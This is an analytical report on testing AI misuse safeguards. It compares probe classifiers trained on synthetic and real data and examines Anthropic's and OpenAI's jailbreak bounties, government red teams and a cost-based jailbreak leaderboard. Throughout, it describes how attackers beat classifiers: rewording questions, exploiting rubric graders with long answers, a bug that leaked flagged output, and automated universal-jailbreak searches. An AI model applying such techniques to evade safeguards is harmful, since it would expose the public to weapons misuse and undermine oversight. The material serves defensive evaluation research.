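Earlier researchers had generally advised developers to favor breadth (more kinds of examples) over depth (more examples of each kind). Checkervarty, Kirch, Dower and colleagues (2026) concluded in *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* that probes may need much more diverse training data to work in new domains. They also found that the effect of the generation method varied greatly between behaviors and was largest for behaviors defined by the intent behind a response. Their results support the advice on breadth, but suggest that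 its value depends on the concept. Leaving out one kind of example does little harm if training on any other kind also prepares the probe for the missing one.

He offers a rough rule for estimating how much more data a mixture needs than a single kind does:

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

K is the number of kinds and T is the AUROC on other kinds. The mixture needs no extra data if transfer is perfect (T = 1), and K times as much if transfer is no better than guessing (T = 0.5). For instruction-following, which has six kinds, the estimate is 1 + 10 × 0.20 = 3.0 from generated examples and 1 + 10 × 0.41 = 5.1 from real ones. The measured medians across the kinds were 6.3 for generated examples and 4.7 for real ones, so a developer who measured transfer only on generated examples would have collected about half the data needed.

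### Synthetic examples compared with real ones

The real examples came from the same sources as the evaluation sets, not from a live chatbot's traffic, and some weren't written by people. They are still a useful comparison because they show how well the same probes can do when the training data closely match the test.

The figures below are mean AUROCs across each concept's evaluation sets, for probes reading one model, Google's Gemma-3-27B. The ranges cover the four models that wrote the synthetic examples, all given detailed prompts.

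| | 80 synthetic examples | 590 synthetic examples | 80 real examples | Largest real set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 0.91–0.93 | 0.93–0.95 | 0.90 | 0.96 (590 examples) |
| Harmful replies | 0.80–0.89 | 0.86–0.91 | 0.93 | 0.95 (170 examples) |
| Instruction-following | 0.60–0.80 | 0.71–0.93 | 0.79 | 0.97 (300 examples) |

Synthetic examples were about as good as real ones for high-stakes situations and clearly worse for harmful replies. For instruction-following, the results depended heavily on which model wrote the synthetic examples. When a probe was trained only on the kind of conversation it would be tested on, it reached an AUROC of 0.99 or 1.00 with real examples, while the median with synthetic examples was between 0.84 and 0.96, depending on the concept. Adding more synthetic examples of the same kind did not close this gap.

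Better prompts sometimes improved the results. For six of the evaluation sets, Checkervarty had Claude Opus 5 read the actual conversations and write five new prompts for generating examples. Examples from the best of the five prompts matched or beat every earlier synthetic set, and on one evaluation set the choice of prompt alone changed the AUROC by 0.23. But this method requires real conversations to imitate, which developers lack for weapons requests.

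A small number of real examples can help even without better prompts. McKenzie and colleagues improved their probes by adding 32 examples from the test setting. Synthetic data was still useful when they had 256 such examples, so developers with some real data still have reason to generate synthetic data.

A separate problem is that testing on generated conversations can make transfer look much better than it is. In Checkervarty's experiments, probes trained on one kind of generated example had a higher AUROC on other generated kinds than on the evaluation conversations. It fell from 0.98 to 0.80 for high-stakes situations, from 0.86 to 0.73 for harmful replies and from 0.80 to 0.66 for instruction-following. This is presumably because conversations from one model resemble each other in ways that real ones don't. Probes trained on real examples had AUROCs of 0.87, 0.74 and 0.63 on the evaluation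 conversations, so the choice between real and generated training examples made little difference except for high-stakes situations.

Checkervarty also tried automated red teaming. He took the conversations that a probe most clearly misclassified, added them to its training data, each with a slightly edited copy that deserved the opposite label, and trained the probe again. After ten rounds, AUROC had risen by 0.12 for instruction-following, 0.05 for high-stakes situations and less than 0.01 for harmful replies. None of the retrained probes did better than a probe trained on the best set of examples written from an ordinary prompt.

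In those runs, the attacking model had a description of the kinds of conversation in the test. When it knew only the concept, the gain for instruction-following fell to about 0.04 and the gain for high-stakes situations to about 0.01. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from the description rather than from what the attacking model found on its own.

### Detectors tested on unfamiliar sources

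Google DeepMind faced distribution shift when it built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. It trained the probes mostly on short inputs and tested them on several kinds of input left out of training. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that this work informed the probes now running in Gemini.

One standard type of probe missed 10% of attacks in short inputs but 88% in very long ones. It combined evidence from the whole text, so a short harmful passage could be outweighed by hundreds of thousands of harmless words. Researchers redesigned the probe to look for the most suspicious short stretch of text, and it missed 3% of the long attacks without having trained on any. Training the standard probe on long inputs also worked, but cost 22 times as much. So when developers know how later inputs will differ from the training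 data, they can sometimes change the detector instead of adding examples.

The redesigned probe still missed 26% of attacks spread over several messages, although its training data included such attacks. It also missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten to disguise their purpose. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model prompted to act as a detector, missed 14% of the first kind and 21% of the second. Kramár and colleagues concluded that probes needed both a suitable design and diverse training data to generalize broadly, and that their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

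In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), who works at the security company Zenity, tested detectors of jailbreaks and other malicious prompts on data from sources not used in training. He combined 18 public datasets, with about 105,000 examples in total, and repeatedly trained a probe on all but one dataset and tested it on the one left out. Probes on one of Meta's Llama models reached an AUROC of 0.912 on the omitted datasets, compared with 0.996 in a conventional test, where training and test examples come from the same datasets. Across four models, the conventional test overstated AUROC by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

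This may be partly because a probe can learn to recognize which dataset an example came from. Fomin trained one to do this, and it was right 96.6% of the time. Many of the datasets contain only malicious or only harmless examples, so for those, recognizing the dataset is enough to get the label right. Anthropic's method offers some protection, since the same model writes both the harmful and the harmless examples and the same kinds of rewriting apply to both. But the extra text from contractors is all harmless, so a classifier could still learn to treat its style as a sign that text is harmless.

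Fomin tried seven remedies, and the best raised performance by only 0.7 points. David and Fomin (2026) later had more success in *Prompted to Discriminate*. They added a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify it, and then had the probe read the activations. This raised AUROC on datasets left out of training by up to about 4 points and helped in 22 of 27 combinations of model and dataset. The meaningless labels A and B worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign". The method takes little extra compute, but the gain is small compared with the gaps Fomin had measured.

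*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examined what such probes learn. The probes were more than 98% accurate on familiar datasets, but recognized fewer than 44% of the harmful requests in two unfamiliar ones, and in some cases almost none. The team then rewrote harmful requests to ask about something innocent while keeping the same sentence structure. Probes trained on the originals still flagged between 63% and 92% of the rewritten requests. Further paraphrasing removed most of these false alarms, so the probes had been reacting largely to the phrasing.

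These results look much worse than those of McKenzie and colleagues, but the tests were different. Wang and colleagues took each probe's harmful training examples from a single dataset, whereas McKenzie and colleagues deliberately generated a wide range of situations and styles. Wang and colleagues also measured accuracy at a fixed threshold. If every score drops on unfamiliar text, accuracy can fall sharply even though the detector still ranks harmful requests above harmless ones. This would still be a problem for developers, who have to set a threshold before the unfamiliar requests arrive.

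### Requests that nobody listed

Fomin also left whole categories of attack out of the training data, which is closer to what happens when a constitution omits a kind of request. Leaving out all the jailbreak datasets lowered accuracy on them only from 70.8% to 69.8%, but leaving out direct harmful requests lowered accuracy on those from 71.1% to 44.6%. The direct-request category consists of two similar datasets, so when Fomin left out only one, training on the other helped the probe detect it. With both left out, the probe missed more than half of the harmful requests, even though it had been trained on many thousands of other attacks.

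Probes can stop improving with more synthetic data and still fail on real conversations. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), researchers trained probes on synthetic conversations to infer characteristics of the user, such as gender. The probes largely stopped improving after 300 to 500 conversations per subcategory, but one type then failed on real Reddit comments because the synthetic conversations hadn't covered the kind of request in those comments.

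The same thing could happen with weapons if a constitution left out a necessary step. Developers could generate ten times as many examples of the listed steps and see no further improvement, and the classifier would do well on new test questions about those steps. The main danger of relying on a list is that neither result would reveal the omission.

If the synthetic training data omits one kind of weapons request, the harm depends on how well training on the other kinds transfers to it. A classifier will catch most requests of the missing kind if transfer is like that for high-stakes situations, but it may do only a little better than guessing if transfer is like that for instruction-following. Training could transfer well between requests that name a controlled chemical, because they have something obvious in common, whichever step they concern. But much of the work would involve ordinary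 chemistry, purchasing and transport, and a question about one of these may look more like harmless traffic than like the other forbidden requests. None of these studies measured transfer between kinds of weapons request, and Checkervarty's results suggest that intuition predicts transfer poorly.

Developers could measure how well training carries over to unlisted categories by leaving each forbidden category out of training in turn and testing the classifier on it. They already have the data, but specialists should write the test questions because generated ones can make transfer look better than it is. If the classifier did well, developers could worry less about missing categories that resemble the listed ones; otherwise, they would know that the list needs to be complete.

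Developers can also make the safeguard depend less on the list of dangerous request types. OpenAI's first classifier for ChatGPT agent flags anything related to biology, so a dangerous request can reach the slower reasoning model without matching a listed type. Kramár and colleagues tested a similar arrangement in which a probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower error rate than either detector alone, although the margins of error were wide. However, this arrangement helps catch an unlisted type of request only if the probe is uncertain about it, because a request that the probe confidently scores as harmless is never passed to the larger model.

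## Bounties for universal jailbreaks

Software companies have long run bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report security flaws. A jailbreak bounty applies this idea to a model's safeguards. The developer chooses a set of dangerous questions, and participants earn money by getting the guarded model to answer them. Participants can adapt when a classifier blocks them, unlike the fixed attacks in Anthropic's automated test.

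Anthropic and OpenAI both run jailbreak bounties on biological or chemical questions and offer their largest rewards for universal jailbreaks. Anthropic has reported how many serious attacks participants found and roughly how hard they tried. OpenAI's announcements list rules and prizes but no results.

### From application to payment

Most of these programs admit only people the company has approved, because it gives them dangerous questions and rewards them for collecting answers. For its first bounty, Anthropic asked applicants about their experience and set them open-ended questions. Sharma and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus score the replies for effort, skill and ethics, and admitted the people with the highest scores. This is a weak check on ethics, because a dishonest applicant can guess what the company wants to read. OpenAI invites biology red teamers it has already vetted and also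 considers new applicants, who in 2025 had to briefly describe their track record and submit a 150-word plan.

Participants then need access to the system they will attack. In the ongoing program described in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), they get free use of a special version that matches the company's most advanced public model and its classifiers. They may use it only for authorized red teaming. Anthropic runs the program through HackerOne, a company that hosts bug bounties, and also uses the program to test whether its monitoring detects the attacks.

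The target questions must be ones the safeguard should block, but a list of the most important questions about building a weapon could itself be dangerous. Sharma and colleagues used ten CBRN questions they considered safe to share. Only four reports contained a passing answer to the hardest question, compared with more than 30 for the easiest, so the choice of questions can make the same safeguard look strong or weak. The team recommended choosing questions that a real attacker would need answered.

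A participant who finds a possible jailbreak submits the model's answers and the message IDs. In the first bounty, if at least two answers seemed to pass, Anthropic retrieved the original exchange and graded it again, so participants couldn't win by editing the answers. Payment increased with the number of questions answered.

### Grading answers with a rubric

The bounties use the same kind of rubric as Anthropic's automated test. A helpful-only model answers the target question several times, and another model extracts the key terms that recur in those answers. A grading model then marks each term as present or absent in the participant's answer. In the bounties, an answer passes if it earns at least half the average score of the helpful-only model's answers.

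The method is quick and fairly consistent, but it counts what an answer mentions rather than testing whether the answer works. As a harmless example, suppose the target question is how to bake sourdough bread, and unguarded answers contain 8 of the rubric's 12 items on average. Four items are then enough to pass. An answer about pizza dough could pass by mentioning flour, kneading, rising times and a hot oven, without explaining how to make a sourdough starter.

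In many of the best entries in Anthropic's first bounty, participants reworded the questions until they sounded harmless, or got the model to write such long answers that they touched on many of the rubric's items. For one question, unguarded answers averaged 9.2 items out of 12, so an answer with five items passed. One submission scored eight without mentioning the dangerous substance in the target question. When Sharma and colleagues read the high-scoring answers themselves, they judged many of them to have little practical use.

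The team probably made this easier by telling the grader to count an item even when the answer buried it in irrelevant text. That instruction makes sense because a real attacker could find the item, but it also rewards long, rambling answers.

Sharma and colleagues concluded that participants had mainly exploited the grading rather than the classifiers. This is plausible but also convenient for Anthropic, because it makes the most successful reports look less serious. The paper prints two such submissions beside an unguarded answer, but readers must trust the company's judgment on the rest. Grading by rubric can also underrate harmful answers. An answer with three crucial details might help an attacker more than one with six general remarks, yet only the longer one would pass. The team acknowledged that its grading could err in both directions.

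### The first bounty

Anthropic received about 800 applications and invited 405 people, most of whom had some jailbreaking experience. Over two months, they attacked a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by the prototype classifiers. The company told them how the system was built and offered up to $15,000 per report.

Not everyone who accepted an invitation made a serious attempt. Sharma and colleagues estimated that 183 participants were active, which they defined as making at least 15 queries and being blocked by the classifiers at least three times. They also estimated that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours.

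Nobody had timed the participants, so the team reconstructed these hours from usage logs. It divided time into slots of equal length, counted the slots in which each person made at least one query, and multiplied the total by the slot length. It surveyed 69 participants and chose the slot length whose estimates best matched the hours they reported. If people overstated their hours, the estimate is too high. The interval is wide because the team tested its method on participants it had set aside and found that ordinary intervals missed the true total too often. The abstract's figure of "more than 3,000 hours" is therefore cautious.

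Participants submitted 113 reports. Sharma and colleagues excluded 28 from the detailed analysis, mostly because they were not applicable or concerned the wrong subject. Nine reports answered more than six of the ten questions at half the detail of an unguarded model, but none answered all ten. When the team required the full detail of an unguarded model, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports.

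One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the harmful output, but a programming error let up to 128 more tokens (roughly 100 words) reach the participant before the answer stopped. Sharma and colleagues did not count this as a classifier failure, which is fair in a paper about classifiers, but an attacker would still have received the text. The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak therefore applies to the classifiers, not to the whole system participants used. Cunningham and colleagues later listed the reliability of this surrounding software as a separate security requirement.

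The team also ran a random 10% sample of the participants' queries on models with different protections. The table shows the share of these queries that got a passing answer.

| Protection | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (helpful-only model) | about 16% |
| Refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The classifiers clearly provided most of the protection. The figure for the helpful-only model is surprisingly low, which Sharma and colleagues suggest is because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the safeguards. As in the automated test, the 0.5% is an average over many attempts, not a determined attacker's chance of success.

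This was a strong result, but the prototype refused so many requests that attackers had far fewer openings than they would in a commercially viable product.

### The public demonstration

In February 2025, Anthropic put a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet online for a week and let the public attack it. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, arranged as levels. Sharma and colleagues reported in an update to their summary on Anthropic's website that 339 people took part, with more than 300,000 exchanges over an estimated 3,700 hours. The same number passed the first question, so the count appears to leave out anyone who didn't.

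Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days. Four participants, one of them a team of two, did so in the last two days. Anthropic judged the team's method to be a universal jailbreak. Another participant's method was a borderline case, because it required changes for some questions and had to include parts of the answer to the last one. The other two answered every question, but not with a single method that met the contest's definition of universal.

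On the third day, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to clear every level and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Different participants won the two prizes, and the company decided to also reward the other two people who cleared every level, for a total of $55,000.

Participants put in somewhat less effort than in the first bounty, so extra hours can't explain why they did better. The system was probably easier to break. The prototype covered all CBRN weapons, while the demonstration covered only chemical weapons and appears to have used the later classifiers, which blocked far less ordinary traffic. Participants also needed a single method that worked on only eight related questions, rather than ten from a wider field.

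Participants in the demonstration also got much better feedback. An automated grader checked their answers straight away, as often as they liked, while participants in the first bounty generally got one retry after learning which answers had passed. Sharma and colleagues pointed out that a real attacker could only test an answer by trying to follow it, which is slow and difficult. They also left the classifiers unchanged all week, while a company defending a real product could investigate suspicious users and update its safeguards.

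The grader made some mistakes, though apparently not enough to matter much. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for the fourth question. The team estimated that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions, and it regraded the two participants who had stopped just short of clearing the last level.

Chance may explain part of the difference between the programs. If a universal jailbreak had been equally likely in every hour of both programs, a single success in their combined 8,420 hours would have fallen in the demonstration 44% of the time (3,700 ÷ 8,420). The demonstration is good evidence that a member of the public could find a universal jailbreak within a week, but weak evidence about how much easier this was than jailbreaking the prototype.

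### Four later campaigns

Cunningham and colleagues reported on four more bounty campaigns in January 2026, each against a different set of classifiers. They counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that obtained passing answers to more than five of eight questions. Some of the nine best reports from the first bounty might have qualified under this definition, even though its headline result was that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

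| System attacked | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.89 |
| Cheap classifier, with a stronger one for flagged exchanges | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 |
| Activation probe, with a stronger classifier for flagged exchanges | 198,000 | 1 | 0.51 |

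Four of the 13 attacks on the oldest system got it to answer all eight questions in half the detail an unguarded model would give. Participants said these attacks took an average of 27 hours to discover. One attack on the second system also got it to answer every question, after 100 hours of work. Nobody in the bounty did this against the final system, and the one high-risk vulnerability in that system took 30 hours to find.

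For the third system, Cunningham and colleagues said only that no single attack in the bounty drew answers to all the questions as detailed as an unguarded model's. This is a weaker claim, because an attack could still have drawn answers to all eight questions with half that detail. Experts working outside the bounty also found universal jailbreaks for that system.

The rates fall steadily down the table, but the rules changed halfway through. Before testing the third system, Anthropic made several changes:

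- It raised the maximum reward to $35,000. Rewards for universal jailbreaks went up, while those for attacks that worked on fewer questions went down.
- It added a 5% bonus for each answer with at least 75% of an unguarded model's detail.
- It replaced four of the eight target questions, and let participants practice on the old questions with the rubrics in front of them.
- It gave participants free access instead of a limited amount of credit.

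Some of these changes should have made the later systems easier to break. Practicing with rubrics shows people which answers the grader accepts, and a larger prize may attract better attackers or persuade them to work longer. But lower rewards for partial success could have discouraged people from reporting an attack that worked on six questions, which would still count as a high-risk vulnerability. The new questions could also have been harder or easier than the old ones. Comparing the first two systems with each other, or the last two, is therefore more reliable than comparing systems from before and after the changes.

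The systems also protected different models, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the first campaign to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the last. Cunningham and colleagues thought this had little effect on the comparison of the first two, because earlier experiments had shown that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers.

Dividing by the number of queries is meant to allow for the unequal effort, but queries measure effort poorly. In the last campaign, participants made about 198,000 attempts in an estimated 1,736 hours, or nearly two a minute. Many of these can't have involved much thought, and some were probably automated. Once queries became free, participants had less reason to save them for promising ideas. If they sent twice as many queries without finding anything new, the vulnerability rate would halve even though the safeguard was no stronger.

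The team left out queries from participants whom the classifiers blocked 5% of the time or less, to exclude people using the free access for something else. This is sensible, but it makes the total number of queries counted depend partly on how strict the classifiers are. A stricter system pushes more participants above 5%, which adds their queries to the total and lowers the reported rate.

### OpenAI's biology bounties

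OpenAI's first biology bounty, *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), covered ChatGPT agent and offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten biology and chemistry questions from a new conversation. The first team to get all ten answered using several different jailbreaks would receive $10,000. That September, *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered the same prizes but also required that the jailbreak not trigger moderation.

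OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the challenge to five biology questions and dropped the separate $10,000 prize. It covered GPT-5.5 only in Codex Desktop, an application for programmers. Testing ran from April 28 to July 27, according to Cyber Security News (2026). Before testing ended, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would turn the bounty into an ongoing private program and double the reward.

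| Announced | System | Questions | Reward for a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 10 | $25,000, first finder only |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 10 | $25,000, first finder only |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop | 5 | $25,000, first finder only |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6, plus GPT-5.5 until July 27 | Not announced | $50,000 |

OpenAI's definition of success is stricter than Anthropic's in some respects. In the programs with published rules, a single prompt had to work on every question, whereas Anthropic looks for a general technique. From September 2025, the attack also had to avoid setting off OpenAI's monitoring. This is realistic, because a real attacker whose account OpenAI bans partway through can't ask the remaining questions. But a jailbreak that obtains several dangerous answers before the monitoring reacts is also worth knowing about, and under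 these rules its finder could receive at most a discretionary award.

The cut from ten questions to five probably made the prize easier to win. If a jailbreak worked on any given question 80% of the time, independently of the others, it would work on all ten about 11% of the time (0.8^10) and on all five about 33% of the time (0.8^5). In practice, a jailbreak that works on one question is more likely to work on the next, so the true difference would be smaller. The five questions could also have been harder.

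OpenAI did not say in any of the four announcements whether anyone had won an earlier round, how many people had taken part or how much it had paid. The larger reward in July 2026 doesn't show whether anyone had won. A company might double a prize because nobody had claimed it, or because someone had and the report showed that such reports were valuable.

There are some signs that testers have found jailbreaks. OpenAI said in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that it reproduces reported jailbreaks, mitigates them and retests. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it had checked the new model against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. But OpenAI also uses internal testers and automated searches, so these statements don't show that a bounty participant found any of the jailbreaks.

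The July announcement said the program would cover OpenAI's frontier models from GPT-5.6 onward, and that the company would tell its researchers about changes in scope. In November 2026, OpenAI raised its rewards again, this time for security flaws in its software. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reported that an exceptional critical flaw could earn $100,000 before bonuses, twice the reward for a universal biology jailbreak.

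### What a fixed prize buys

A prize is cheap for the company because participants bear most of the risk. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in its first bounty, or about $20 per estimated hour of work (confidence interval $13 to $29). The public demonstration cost about $15 an hour. Skilled security researchers could earn much more elsewhere, so many participants must have been hoping for a large prize or taking part out of interest.

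A participant who thinks about the money has to weigh the prize against the odds. For someone who expects to spend 40 hours and has a 5% chance of winning $25,000, the expected pay is about $31 an hour:

0.05 × $25,000 ÷ 40 = $31.25

Doubling the prize doubles a participant's expected payout if the odds of winning stay the same. But if only the first finder is paid, a larger prize may worsen those odds by attracting more competitors. People who think someone else is ahead may give up, and someone who finds a different universal jailbreak a day later has little reason to report it, although the developer needs to know about both.

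Anthropic's ongoing program avoids this problem by offering up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. As of its July 2026 announcement, OpenAI also no longer limits the reward to the first finder. These rewards should keep people searching after the first success, but the company can't know in advance how much it will spend.

A participant who expects the reward to rise might delay reporting a jailbreak. When OpenAI raised its software bounties, it reduced this incentive by promising to make up the difference on awards from the previous 30 days. Pogorelec also described bonuses for high-quality reports and for researchers who keep contributing, which give people a reason to take part even when they don't expect to win the top prize.

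An unclaimed prize is hard to interpret without an estimate of how hard people tried to win it. If 183 people spend thousands of hours on a task and nobody succeeds, the task is probably difficult for people like them. If a company reveals only that nobody has won, readers can't tell whether a hundred specialists worked for months or a dozen people tried for an afternoon and decided that $25,000 wasn't worth more of their time. Anthropic's estimates of hours and queries are imperfect, but they make its results much more informative than an unclaimed prize alone.

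Companies can also spend the money on automated searches, which don't depend on anyone's motivation. OpenAI said it used more than 700,000 A100 GPU-hours to search for universal jailbreaks automatically before releasing GPT-5.6. At an assumed $1 per GPU-hour, that would cost as much as 14 prizes of $50,000. It makes sense to do both, because an automated search can run every night and a bounty may bring in people with ideas that OpenAI's researchers didn't have.

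### Why the search may stop at half detail

In the first bounty, an answer passed if it had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer, and any further detail earned nothing extra. Participants learned only whether each answer had passed, not its score. Once an answer passed, it made sense to move on to the next question.

The finding that no report fully answered more than five questions is less impressive than it sounds, because Anthropic wasn't paying anyone to answer questions fully. Someone with a half-detailed answer might have obtained the rest with another hour's work. Sharma and colleagues acknowledged that participants might have found more powerful attacks with enough incentive. The result for half-detailed answers doesn't have this weakness, because participants with fewer than ten passing answers still had a reason to continue.

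A threshold of half the detail gives Anthropic an early warning, since an attack that gets half of an answer today may be improved to get all of it. Participants also don't have to extract the most dangerous details to get paid. If Anthropic had paid only for complete answers, it might have received fewer reports and learned about some weaknesses later.

In the later campaigns, the 5% bonus for each especially detailed answer gave participants a reason to continue past 50% detail, but no financial reason to go beyond 75%. An attack with eight such answers would earn about 40% more, or 48% if the bonuses compound. As long as a rubric measures detail, some of the extra effort may go into answers that mention more items without being more useful.

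A company could deal with this by having specialists examine the few best reports, and by paying a further bonus for answers that would really help an attacker. In the first bounty, only nine reports answered more than six questions, so the review would have needed few specialists. It would also have given people more reason to trust the judgment about which reports had merely exploited the grading, especially if the specialists didn't work for Anthropic.

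### The case for and against secrecy

Anthropic and OpenAI both require participants in their ongoing programs to sign nondisclosure agreements. Anthropic's participants may reveal that the program exists and that they belong to it, but they need permission to disclose jailbreaks (including fixed ones), test questions, other participants' identities, or details of the models and classifiers. Under OpenAI's published rules from 2025 and April 2026, the nondisclosure requirement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

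The case for secrecy is strongest for the jailbreaks themselves. A universal jailbreak is useful to anyone who can copy it, including people who could never have found it. Software security researchers often publish a flaw after the company has fixed it, because the fix usually stops that flaw from being exploited on any system that installs it. A classifier trained to block one jailbreak may still miss a close variant, so publishing the jailbreak can remain risky after the fix. The same jailbreak might also work on another company's model.

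Developers also have good reasons to protect the questions and rubrics, which reveal to an attacker what information the developer considers dangerous. A company also can't reuse its questions if people can prepare for them. Anthropic released old questions to participants in its later campaigns, but only after replacing them, and the agreement still covered them.

Secrecy also hinders the research. Academics need to publish and independent researchers need to build a reputation, so some of the people best able to break a safeguard may not join. Those who do join can't warn other developers about a shared weakness unless the company agrees. If a participant believes the company has wrongly dismissed a serious jailbreak as an exploit of the grading, nobody outside the program can examine the evidence. Anthropic has sole discretion over which jailbreaks qualify, and it may publish the data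 participants submit, but the participants may not.

Secrecy is easier to justify for working prompts than for overall results. Anthropic has published the number of queries, the number of serious vulnerabilities and the time it took to find them, without revealing enough for a reader to repeat the attacks. OpenAI could release the same figures for its biology bounties while keeping every prompt and question secret. Companies could also let an outside body inspect the reports in confidence and confirm the counts, so that the public wouldn't have to rely entirely on the developer's account of how well its own safeguard worked.

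## Expert red teams at institutes, contractors and other companies

Expert red teams are made up of professionals who break safeguards. An open bounty depends on who turns up and how long they stay interested, but a salaried team can spend months building tools that may be useful only against a later model. A developer can also trust a small team with things it wouldn't give several hundred strangers, such as access to an unreleased model. The team normally reports its findings to the developer first, so the developer can respond before anyone else hears about them.

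The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organization founded in 2023, has one of the most experienced of these teams. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), by a member of the team, describes two years of searching for universal jailbreaks with most of the leading developers. The team had recently worked with OpenAI on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, and with Anthropic on its constitutional classifiers. In both cases it found attacks, reported them and helped the company fix them. AISI describes its collaborations with the two companies as voluntary. In May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft that also includes safeguard testing.

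Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. In late 2024, the two institutes jointly evaluated an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, but it measured the model's skill at cyberattacks rather than the strength of its safeguards. Kimi K3's developer has released the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. Anyone who has them can remove the safeguards, as Davies pointed out, so there is less reason to measure how long a jailbreak takes.

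### Hours to a universal jailbreak

AISI's team uses the time it takes to find a universal jailbreak as a rough measure of a safeguard's strength. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two models released six months apart and reports that the later one took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak for requests for help with biological misuse. Davies put the times at about 10 minutes for the earlier model and more than seven hours for the later one.

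AISI doesn't name the two models, because it wants to show general trends rather than compare companies. Its report covers only models released up to October 2025.

The government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), called the change "a roughly 40-fold improvement", which is probably too generous. The team broke the earlier model with a public attack it already knew, so the 10 minutes mostly measure how long it takes to try a known attack. For the later model, the team presumably had to look for a new one. If the earlier model's developer had blocked the public attack, the team might have needed several hours for that model too, and the ratio would have been far smaller.

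There is also an error in the other direction. Davies said his team builds more sophisticated attacks each time the defenders make progress. An hour of its work was therefore probably worth more against the later model than against the earlier one, which makes the safeguards' improvement look smaller than it was. Two measurements on two models are too few to correct for either effect or to establish a trend.

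Davies's other figures vary widely with the subject and the model being attacked. One model withstood requests about biological misuse for around five hours but gave way on other harmful subjects in about 10 minutes. Among the latest models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. A company can therefore accurately describe its weapons safeguards as strong while people on social media post examples of the same model saying other things it shouldn't.

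Davies attributed the larger gains in resistance to deliberate investment, such as separate classifiers and extra safety training. The improvement doesn't seem to come from models getting smarter. In a competition run by AISI and the security company Grey Swan AI, people attacked many models, and Davies compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, the specialists' science test. The scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097).

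Even in the seven-hour result, a specialist team broke the safeguard in about a working day. AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested.

### Different attackers, same safeguard

The clearest evidence that the choice of attacker matters comes from Anthropic's two-stage system, in which a classifier that uses little compute passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger one. In the bounty, no single attack obtained answers to all eight questions in the detail an unguarded model would give. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the same system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

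Bounty participants had made hundreds of thousands of attempts, and the five serious attacks they found took an average of 33 hours each. The experts probably succeeded because of their skill and software, but the footnote omits who they were, how long they worked and what their tools did. Without those details, readers can't tell whether the skill or the software alone would have been enough.

The contrast also depends on how "universal jailbreak" is defined. Cunningham and colleagues define it as a strategy that works on a majority of the target questions. Each of the five serious attacks from the bounty got answers to at least six of the eight questions, so by that definition the participants also found universal jailbreaks. They fell short only of the stricter standard, which requires a fully detailed answer to every question. The experts presumably met that standard, because the footnote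 is attached to the sentence about it and begins with "However".

In February 2026, AISI reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that a fully automated attack had produced universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's constitutional classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. The attack was run from accounts exempt from bans.

### The price of a reliable attack

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures the strength of safeguards in dollars instead of hours. In July 2026 it launched a public leaderboard that ranks models by how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the method used to test the flagship models of four companies.

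They used each company's API, the interface through which programmers send requests to a model. Every attack was a single message, sometimes with a scripted follow-up. The team collected 67 building blocks for attacks, mostly by adapting ideas from published research, code repositories and online forums. These can form more than 100 million combinations. Software picked 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

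The attacks had to obtain answers to 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half were technical questions whose content was dangerous in itself, and half stated a harmful aim more openly. A jailbroken open-weight model helped write the requests. Specialists supplied by two contractors, Nemesys Insights and Cyber Sierra, then reviewed the technical half, with two of them rating each question.

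OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini graded the answers. An attack succeeded on a request if the answer was substantially helpful, addressed the actual request and contained at least half of the harmful items on a rubric. An attack counted as universal in a domain if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests, or 54 of 72.

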